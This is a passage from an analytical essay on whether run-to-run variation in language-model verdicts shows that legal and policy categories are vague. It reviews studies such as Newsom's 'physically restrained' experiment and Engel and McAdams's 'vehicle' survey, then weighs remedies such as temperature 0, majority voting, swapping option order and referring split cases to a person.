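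The human sample should judge the same texts. In the isolated condition, each person would have to judge only one case, since people remember what they have read. With 100 people per case, the standard error near the boundary would be about 5 percentage points, and covering the seven cases closest to it would take 700 people. Another group would judge the whole series twice, a few weeks apart, once upwards and once downwards, with half starting in each direction. The hidden condition has no exact human equivalent, because removing earlier answers from the screen doesn't make people forget them.

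## Is variation between runs an error or evidence that the concept is vague?

A split in a model's verdicts is evidence that a category is vague only if the model splits more often on borderline cases than on clear ones, and the evidence that models do this is weak. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, found that GPT-3.5 called a bicycle a vehicle in all 100 runs, although a third of survey respondents disagreed. Even when a split is evidence of vagueness, it can be unfair to the person who receives only one of the verdicts.

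### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Judge Kevin Newsom argued for treating variation as information in a separate opinion in *Deleon*. Like Rosenbaum, he thought the earlier decisions that bound the court were wrong. He asked ChatGPT and Claude for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", then asked Claude again and got a slightly different answer. This worried him, because the definitions in a printed dictionary don't change within seconds.

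He then put the question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times each, in a new chat each time. The answers varied in length and examples, but Newsom found a "common core" in all 30, which was that restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. He saw the variation as a virtue, reasoning that if you asked every speaker of American English for a definition, the wording would vary in the same way, and the common core of their answers would be the ordinary meaning.

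This experiment measured variation in wording, not in verdicts. A model can phrase a definition in ten ways and still classify every case the same way each time. Newsom did not ask models to apply a term to the facts of a case, though he notes that other researchers do.

Judges disagree about how the phrase applies to facts like Deleon's. Rosenbaum counts at least five other federal appeals courts that require more than a pointed gun, four that do not, and one that weighs five factors. Judges also rely on precedent and official commentary, so they may not be disagreeing about ordinary meaning. Still, the 30 definitions were similar, and none indicated that the phrase's application to such facts is disputed.

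### One hundred verdicts on each object

Engel and McAdams collected verdicts instead of definitions, using a standard puzzle from legal philosophy about what counts as a vehicle under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge 25 objects 100 times each at temperature 1. They avoided the more accurate GPT-4 because they wanted to see when a question was a close call and feared GPT-4 would suppress minority answers.

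They compared the results with Kevin Tobia's survey of 2,835 Americans recruited online. Every published share is a multiple of 1/73, which suggests that only about 73 people judged each object. A share near 50% would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

| Object | People who said "yes" | GPT-3.5's "yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 100% |
| Aeroplane | 74% | 100% |
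| Bicycle | 67% | 100% |
| Wheelchair | 51% | Over 85% |
| Toy car | 30% | Over 85% |
| Drone | 19% | Over 85% |
| Crutches | 5% | 0% |

The survey is an imperfect standard, since 7% of respondents denied that a "vehicle" is a vehicle. But carelessness on that scale can't explain the gaps for bicycles and drones. GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in all 100 runs for 14 of the 25 objects, and Engel and McAdams conclude that this attempt to reproduce the survey failed.

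They then tried three other prompts. Asking the model to define "vehicle" before classifying each object made the verdicts more extreme, with 12 objects at 100%. Next, they told the model about the survey and asked what percentage of people had said "yes". The average estimate was close to 50% for almost every object, while single estimates ranged from 0 to 100. People had largely agreed about trucks and crutches, so in this format a wide spread between runs was a poor indicator of how divided people were.

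The last prompt asked the same question but offered seven answers, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". Its results came closest to the survey's, although they still overestimated how many people would accept toy cars, drones and roller skates. They did not differ significantly from the survey's results (p = 0.28), whereas p was below 0.01 for each of the other prompts.

Engel and McAdams consider this a success but acknowledge that a non-significant result doesn't prove a match. The test also compares the two sets of 25 percentages without pairing them by object, so it would give the same result if trucks and crutches swapped percentages. Engel and McAdams picked the best of four prompts using the same 25 objects, so the match may be worse for other words. Tobia published his results in 2020, so they may have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

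More importantly, the successful prompt asked the model to estimate other people's verdicts, not to give its own. A model can estimate these well without varying at all, for example by answering "about half of them" every time it is asked about a wheelchair. The result therefore supports asking models about public opinion, but not treating their run-to-run variation as evidence that a concept is vague.

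### One model or many speakers?

*LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?* is a reply to Newsom on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. The post reports the results of asking ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, the question from *Snell*. The answer amounted to "yes" 68 times, "no" 18 times and "it could be" 14 times.

They argue that the answers must be subjective opinion, because empirical facts don't change when someone asks again. This goes too far, since people also change their answers about borderline items when psychologists retest them, yet a survey of those people still produces data. If another 100 runs gave about 68 "yes" answers, the 68% would be a stable fact about ChatGPT, though it might not be evidence about English speakers.

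The writers have a better argument when they call repeated answers "the opinion of the one" and contrast them with "data from the many". A hundred survey respondents have each learned the word in their own way, whereas 100 runs all draw on the same model. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of that model's probabilities but don't bring those probabilities closer to what people think, so more runs of GPT-3.5 would not close the 33-point gap for bicycles.

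A defender of Newsom could reply that one model may represent many speakers because it learned from their writing. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein explain in *Generative Misinterpretation* that a language model represents the statistical distribution of text, and that generating text samples from that distribution. If a model perfectly predicted how a randomly chosen speaker would answer, repeated runs would be as good as a survey.

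But people seldom write down whether they think a drone is a vehicle, so the model has to infer their answers from other uses of the word. Developers also train chatbots to answer as one helpful assistant rather than as a random member of the public. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, they do this with feedback from small and unrepresentative groups. Such training may change the split even though people's use of the word hasn't changed. When Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1, for example, only the one trained as a chatbot had a strong yes–no bias.

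Temperature also affects the split. If the model answers in one word, a 60/40 split at temperature 1 becomes unanimous at temperature 0. Temperature 1 is the least arbitrary choice because it leaves the model's probabilities as they are, but it can't undo the effects of training on them. Newsom used ordinary chat windows, where he could not set the temperature or find out what it was.

### Which wording gives the right split?

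Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a model to interpret the law has to close two gaps. The "reliability gap" is that small changes in the model, the prompt or the settings may change the result. The "epistemic gap" is that even a perfectly repeatable result may measure the wrong thing. Their example is a survey that asks people who buy breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. However large and careful the survey, it would measure opinions and not the temperature.

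Grimmelmann and colleagues criticise an experiment by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman on a prenuptial agreement that depended on when "a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model which date counts if someone files a petition, withdraws it and files another years later. The model gave "second" a probability of 94.7% and "first" 0.7%, which makes the question look almost settled. But Grimmelmann and colleagues report that the results of Arbel and Hoffman's case studies change with the model, the prompt and minor technical details, sometimes enough to change who wins the case.

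Using the same model, prompt and temperature every time would make the split between answers repeatable, but Grimmelman and colleagues point out that each arbitrary choice widens the epistemic gap. The experimenter would have to explain why this split measures the word's meaning better than the split another prompt would give.

Some changes in the split are reasonable. GPT-3.5 applied the word "vehicle" more cautiously when Engel and McAdams told it that the question concerned a ban on vehicles in a park, and people may also understand the word more narrowly in that context. A change in the split counts against a model only if the question has stayed the same.

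The Volokh Conspiracy also told ChatGPT that its "yes" about the trampoline was incorrect, asked again, and got a "no". This shows that a user can change the model's answer by disputing it. It doesn't explain the split in the blog's 100 answers or undermine Newsom's 30 definitions, since he started a new chat each time.

They prefer to search a large collection of texts for how people use a word. Results on the same 25 objects have been mixed. Engel and McAdams report that Tobia found this method a poor guide to the answers to his survey because it mainly picks up a word's typical uses, while a later analysis by Justin Sytsma found close agreement.

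### A model that never varies

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, worry about models that vary too little. They define ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people would normally work out its meaning. They use "ambiguity" to include vagueness. For vague terms, the danger is that the model gives every borderline case a definite label, so nobody notices that the case was borderline.

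In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. People and institutions often decide what vague terms mean, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because one model can apply the same interpretation to an enormous number of cases, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no formal way to appeal.

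Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. Their argument is conceptual and relies on examples, so it doesn't show how often collapse occurs or how much harm it does. The bicycle result fits their description. So does Tabach's finding that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose 50% for "slightly" in all 30 runs. In both cases, someone who took consistency as a sign of a clear concept would have been wrong.

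Variation between runs doesn't prevent ambiguity collapse. If a model's output is "yes" in 60% of runs, each user sees one confident answer, and only someone who repeats the question will discover the split. A hedged answer shows the uncertainty immediately. Grimmelman and colleagues describe how Judge Joshua Deahl asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for 80 minutes when it is 98°F outside, and got a clear "yes". When he asked about leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F, the answers amounted to "it depends". He treated this difference, which a prompt allowing only "yes" or "no" would have hidden, as modest evidence of what is common knowledge.

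### Measuring ambiguity with simulated people

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, do use variation in a model's interpretations to measure ambiguity, but the variation comes from different simulated people and not from repeating one prompt. Their measure, DELTA, asks a group of raters whether a policy permits each of a set of cases and whether it prohibits them. A rater scores 1 for "permitted, not prohibited", 0 for the reverse, and 0.5 for giving the same answer to both questions. If m is the average score for a case, the disagreement is

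d = 4m(1 − m)

For each case, d is the chance that two independent verdicts differ, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1. A 60/40 split gives a d of 0.96. The ambiguity of the policy is the average of d over all cases.

The formula separates the two sources of disagreement in Hampton's chess example. If half the raters firmly say "permitted" and half firmly say "prohibited", d is 1 and all of it comes from differences between people. If every rater scores 0.5, d is also 1, but all from each person's indecision.

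In the automated version, GPT-5 invented the raters, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the cases in each role. Assigning a role alone gave too narrow a range of answers, so the model first wrote a paragraph about the rater's values and concerns. This is further evidence that a model does not produce the variety of a population unless someone builds it into the prompt.

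Dong and colleagues tested the automated scores on 20 campus speech policies and 20 real controversies. Thirty people, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged the cases under each policy. The rank correlation between the automated and human scores was 0.48, which they call moderate. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well.

A score of 0.5 doesn't always mean that a case is borderline. Dong and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself under a policy that students cannot use AI for their homework. The policy neither prohibits this nor expressly permits it, so it may just not cover the case. A simulated rater who answers "no" to both questions also scores 0.5, and several models in Cheung and colleagues' experiments tended to answer that way. Some of the measured ambiguity could therefore come from a bias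 towards "no".

### When would a 60/40 split be evidence?

Suppose a model says that a thief "physically restrained" a cashier in 60 of 100 runs. How strongly this split suggests that the case is borderline depends on how often the model splits on borderline and on clear cases. Suppose, for illustration, that it splits on 20% of borderline cases and 5% of clear ones, and that a case is equally likely to be either. A split then raises the probability that the case is borderline from 50% to 80%, while a unanimous result lowers it only to 46%.

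The model's splits should also match human disagreement. Ideally, if 60% of runs give the answer "restrained", about 60% of people would too. For detecting vagueness, it would be enough for runs to split more evenly on cases that divide people more evenly. GPT-3.5's own verdicts on vehicles fit poorly even by that standard. Purushothama and colleagues found only a moderate match with people for GPT-4 and a weaker one for the other models, and Temkit's models were unanimous on most of the items labelled ambiguous.

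Even perfect calibration would show only that people disagree with each other, not that any of them are unsure. Retesting the same people could show whether they also change their own answers on the cases where the model's answers vary between runs.

The split should also persist under changes that don't affect the meaning, such as reordering the options. Suppose "restrained" wins 60% of runs when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The order matters, but the case is close either way. If the figures are instead 60% and 99%, averaging the log-odds gives about 92%. The model then favors "restrained" fairly clearly, and the case looked close when "restrained" came first only because the model strongly prefers the second position.

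If several models each give varying answers on the same case, the cause is more likely to be the case itself than one company's training. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, though, the correlations between different models' stability scores were low. Models may also share a weakness because they learned from similar text, so agreement between them can't replace a comparison with people.

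Two models can also give opposite verdicts even when each is consistent across runs. Dong and colleagues cite research in which different systems applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time. They also describe work by He and colleagues (2026), who measure a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of the verdicts from a panel of models. This method can detect disagreements that running one model repeatedly would miss, but it needs the same check against human judgments.

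Finally, a split may come from missing facts or from a problem that is too hard for the model. An experimenter can add the relevant facts and see whether the split remains. Dong and colleagues cite a similar 2019 study of people by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and they still disagreed on many examples after receiving more context.

### One litigant, one verdict

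If a 60/40 split meets all these conditions and the category really is vague, neither verdict misuses the word. But two people with identical cases would still get different verdicts 48% of the time, and no one could give either of them a reason for the difference. In The Volokh Conspiracy's test, 49% of the pairs of answers about the trampoline differ.

Human judges disagree too, but a judge has to give reasons, and a higher court can review them. A model also writes reasons, but when the models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested reached opposite verdicts on the same question, a legal expert found both analyses sound. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that a judgment is legitimate because someone has worked from the legal sources to a conclusion, and that persuasive text alone doesn't show that anyone has done so.

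Newsom largely avoided this problem because he read all 30 answers, published them and decided the case himself. But when a refund desk runs a model once and sends out the result, a customer whose request is denied doesn't learn that four runs in ten would have approved it.

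## Which remedies make verdicts more consistent, and do they make them better?

Several remedies make verdicts more consistent, but there is little evidence that the verdicts are any better. For example, a refund desk could run its model five times on each request and send out the majority verdict. This works well if the model approves a request nine times in ten, but if it approves six times in ten, the majority verdict is almost as unpredictable as a single run. If something biases every run in the same direction, voting can strengthen the bias.

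| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | Random sampling | Hides how evenly the model is split |
| Majority vote | Random sampling | One call per vote |
| Both orders, tie if they disagree | Position bias | Twice the calls, some correct verdicts lost |
| Average over option orders | Position bias | At least one call per order |
| Fresh context for each case | Influence of earlier cases | Higher price, no examples to learn from |
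| Mixed batches | One-sided histories | Someone must guess the verdicts beforehand |
| Re-deciding past cases | Wrong recorded decisions | Extra calls, new errors |
| Sharper rules | Different readings of a rule | Can change what the rule means |
| "Undecided" verdict | Opposite automatic verdicts | A person's time |

### Temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling and costs nothing extra. However, rounding still changes some verdicts, and some recent models don't offer the setting. Norman and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

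This gives customers with identical requests the same verdict, which is fairer. But it doesn't settle which verdict is right in a borderline case, and it hides that the case was borderline. A small change in the prompt could reverse the verdict for all of those customers.

Temperature 0 may also reduce accuracy. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) used 900 conversations in which students explained their answers to a maths question on Khan Academy. Models decided whether each student had met two or three criteria, and Frohn compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three trained people. Agreement among the three people varied by criterion, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.66 and 0.91. The table gives the models' agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance.

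| Model | Temperature 0, one run | Temperature 1, one run | Temperature 1, majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The result for GPT-5.4 Nano is odd. Its runs at temperature 1 nearly always agreed with each other, so one would expect temperature 0 to produce mostly the same verdicts. The cause is unclear, and other small models may not behave the same way.

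### Majority votes

If each run independently approves a request with probability 0.9, a majority of five runs approves it 99.1% of the time. Two such majority verdicts on the same request disagree 1.7% of the time (2 × 0.9914 × 0.0086), compared with 18% for two single runs.

| p | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of five disagree | Two majorities of 21 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
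| 0.8 | 32% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 27% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting therefore helps least on the most borderline cases. At p = 0.6 it takes about 90 votes to bring disagreement below 5%, and at p = 0.5 adding votes doesn't reduce it.

Voting can't remove a bias that all the runs share. Suppose that listing APPROVE first raises the probability that a single run approves a case from 40% to 60%. A majority of five runs then approves it 68% of the time, and a majority of 21 approves it 83% of the time. More votes make the verdict more predictable, but they also make it more likely to be approval, when most runs would have rejected the case without the bias.

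In Frohn's study, repeated runs already agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.886 to 0.969, and increasing the number of votes from one to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. Cost rises in proportion to the number of votes, so seven votes from GPT-5.4 would cost about $22.50 per 1,000 decisions instead of $3.22. Letting GPT-5.4 reason a little before answering raised its kappa from 0.70 to 0.76 for $3.95, but made the two smaller GPT models worse. These results cover all the decisions together, so they don't show how voting affected the few where the runs split.

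Frohn notes that voting improved accuracy by 4% to 18% in earlier research on arithmetic and common-sense problems. Wrong calculations can produce many different answers, so the right answer can win the vote more easily than it can with a yes-or-no verdict, where all the errors fall on the same answer.

Votes from different models can cancel a bias that only one of them has. Feng and colleagues tested two panels of three models and found that swapping the answers caused 2% to 13% less inconsistency in each panel than in its best member. Debate between copies of one model was less successful. It raised Qwen 3 4B's inconsistency on easy pairs from 12.9% to 33.4%, though it helped a larger Qwen model on hard pairs.

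### Repeatable but wrong

The clearest evidence that consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct comes from essay scoring. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which awards 0 to 1,000 points. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

One or two runs were enough for a reliability of 0.80, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. But the models differed greatly in how strict they were. Llama 3.3 70B's average was 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 189 points below. Averaging more runs of Sonnet 4.6 makes its score more precise but leaves it much too low (Sunkavalli). Setting the temperature to 0 didn't help either, since it moved the average by at most nine points for any of the 11 models tested.

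The usual check, correlation with human scores, would not have revealed this, because a correlation stays the same if a model deducts 200 points from every essay. The correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model.

Subtracting a model's average error on 100 human-scored essays from its scores on other essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Using only ten human-scored essays reduced it to 167. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the study. The human scores came from websites for practice essays and also contain errors, which may explain some of the mismatches.

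Such a correction also becomes outdated when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' tests, but it ranked third from last among all 21 judges in agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench (a kappa of 0.29).

Their results also show how a headline figure can leave out borderline cases. On MT-Bench, judges that matched people's verdicts about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.5. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but correcting 85% for a one-in-three chance of agreeing lowers it only to 0.78. The rest of the gap more likely arises because the 85% excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa probably includes them.

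### Judging in both orders

Judging two answers in both orders takes twice as many model calls. The usual rule is that an answer must win in both orders, and any other result is a tie. The hypothetical judge from earlier picks answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second. Under this rule, A wins 40% of the time, B wins 10%, and half the comparisons are ties.

If someone repeats the whole procedure, the two results have opposite winners only 8% of the time, compared with 50% for two single verdicts in opposite orders. The rule therefore prevents most reversals, but half the time one result is a tie and the other is not. *Judging the Judges* found that the rule also discards some correct verdicts.

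Comparisons by people would produce many ties too. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different graduate students, whose verdicts were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 7.2% and 25.0%. The human figures include disagreement between students, so they don't show that the students had a stronger position bias.

For a choice such as "approve or deny", the user can average the log-odds over both orders instead of recording a tie when the verdicts differ. Averaging cancels a constant preference for one position. A list of five options has 120 possible orders, but rotating the list puts every option in every position once with only five orders. A preference for a label or for the word "no" remains unless the user also varies the labels and wording. Nobody appears to have tested whether averaging over option orders brings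 verdicts on vague legal or policy categories closer to people's.

### Fresh contexts and mixed batches

Judging each case in a fresh context, as Temkit advises for important cases, removes the influence of earlier cases. It costs more because it gives up prompt caching, a discount for text the model has already processed, though some of the discount should remain. Frohn notes that caching also works for a fixed rubric at the start of every prompt.

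Models may not apply a sensible standard even when they judge each case in a fresh context. Temkit's models were stricter about code when they judged it alone, perhaps unrealistically so. DeepSeek made fewer mistakes on simple refund requests when it saw correctly decided ones first.

Where fresh contexts are too expensive to use for every case, Temkit suggests using them only for cases the model is uncertain about, and batching the rest with expected-yes and expected-no cases mixed together. To test mixing, Temkit had three models judge all 21 items on a subject in one conversation, using two different orders. One order put the clearly good items first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clearly bad ones. The other alternated the expected verdicts.

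In the sorted version, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% at the start to 100% by position 14. Because the clearly bad items come last, a perfect judge would show much the same rise, which Temkit calls drift. Overall, the mixed version showed a significant bias and the sorted version did not. Temkit interprets that bias as a shift towards "no", although the main experiment's data contradict the same interpretation for mixed histories. The test therefore gives little support for mixing. Shuffling the cases at random at least doesn't require guessing the verdicts first.

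### Checking past decisions before using them

Yao and colleagues tested a remedy for wrongly recorded decisions in a database of refund and insurance cases. Before DeepSeek saw a past case, a checking model (DeepSeek itself or Claude Haiku 5.5) decided the case again from its facts, and the new decision replaced the recorded one. The most thorough version took three extra calls per request.

The researchers aimed to cut the shift caused by wrong labels by at least 70%. When they reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions at random, four versions of the check cut the shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, but each estimate was compatible with no reduction. The checking models also made mistakes. Even when every recorded decision was correct, 22% to 30% of DeepSeek's verdicts differed from those it gave without the check, compared with 15% when the researchers repeated the run without it. The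 increase over 15% was clearly more than chance for only one of the four versions.

An additional analysis counted only movement toward the reversed decisions and gave a better result. Checking reduced DeepSeek's shift from 18.3 points with random errors, and from 40.2 points with errors in the highest-ranked cases, to between −2.0 and 9.8 points. Showing the past cases without decisions reduced the shift to 2.9 points with random errors and 16.7 points with errors in the highest-ranked cases, and required no extra calls.

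### Sharper rules

Clearer rules can make models agree without making their verdicts right. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes small edits to five vague rules for chatbots, chosen to make a panel of models agree about which responses comply. The entropy of the panel's verdicts fell to nearly zero. But one edit changed an instruction not to "promote and condone" something into an instruction to "discourage and oppose" it. A neutral answer would comply with the original rule but break the new one, although most annotators saw no substantial change in meaning.

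*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying parts of a scoring rubric made models' verdicts agree more with each other, but not with people's. On a collection of summaries, clarifying the clauses on which the models disagreed increased their agreement, while editing the same number of other clauses did not. Disagreement between runs of the same model fell for two small models and rose for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The paper recommends using disagreement between models to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean.

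Rules can also conflict, so that a judge's verdict on the whole set contradicts its verdicts on the individual rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), revised rules that included an explicit order of priority reduced this inconsistency. Training Gemma 4 31B to be consistent also reduced it, but changed 36.4% of the model's verdicts on the whole set of rules. Greater consistency doesn't show whether the new verdicts are better.

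Researchers often refine their categories by struggling with borderline cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model that labels every case removes that opportunity, and they suggest that it may be better to report the uncertainty or reconsider the categories.

### Passing undecided cases to a person

Suppose the refund desk runs its model ten times on each request and sends the request to a person unless at least nine runs agree. A person then handles 95% of requests with p = 0.6, 26% of those with p = 0.9, and less than 1% of those with p = 0.99. If the runs are independent, two identical requests get opposite automatic verdicts less than 0.1% of the time, whatever p is. Majority voting can't keep the rate that low on borderline cases.

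A person who reviews the cases on which runs disagree may also be inconsistent, but can ask for missing facts and explain the decision. Referring only those cases misses any on which every run gives the same wrong verdict. Most items labelled ambiguous in Temkit's experiment got the same verdict in all ten runs, so they would not have been referred. Running each case with both option orders would catch some of these.

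*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a similar test for legal research, in which a system chooses the court ruling that a passage needs, or none if the right one is missing. One of its policies accepts an answer only when two different models agree and sends the rest for review. The paper scores each policy as

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

where k is the cost of a wrong citation relative to an unnecessary review. It uses values of 1, 5 and 10 for illustration, because its authors know of no measured value for legal research. This task has correct answers, so it doesn't test referral on a vague category, and there seems to be no published test that does.

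A similar comparison can help set the threshold for referral. If an error is k times as bad as a referral, referring a case is better whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1/k. With k = 10, a verdict should be at least 90% likely to be right before it goes out automatically. A verdict that comes up in nine runs out of ten isn't necessarily 90% likely to be right, so the desk has to compare the model's verdicts with human verdicts on similar cases.

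### How to report a borderline verdict

Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a judge should swap the order of the answers, repeat each comparison at least three times, and correct for chance when measuring the judge's agreement with people. The procedure below uses ten runs because three are too few to identify borderline cases. If a judge gives one verdict with probability p = 0.9, all three runs agree 73% of the time.

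1. Choose the referral threshold before seeing any verdicts, for example at least nine matching runs out of ten, and test it on cases that people have already judged.
2. Run the case ten times at temperature 1, or at the model's fixed setting, and record the model version and the date.
3. List the options in one order for five runs and in the other order for the other five.
4. Start every run in a fresh context. If the prompt has to include past cases, report their facts and recorded decisions, and repeat the test without them.
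5. Report the split for each order as well as the total. With ten runs, a 60% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a precise estimate needs 100 runs or more.
6. Refer the case to a person if the total misses the threshold or the two orders favour different verdicts.

For the thief standing in the storeroom doorway, the report might read: "The model answered 'restrained' in 6 of 10 runs, including 4 of the 5 that listed 'restrained' first and 2 of the 5 that listed it second. Each run used a fresh context with no past cases. The threshold was 9 of 10, so the case was referred to a person."
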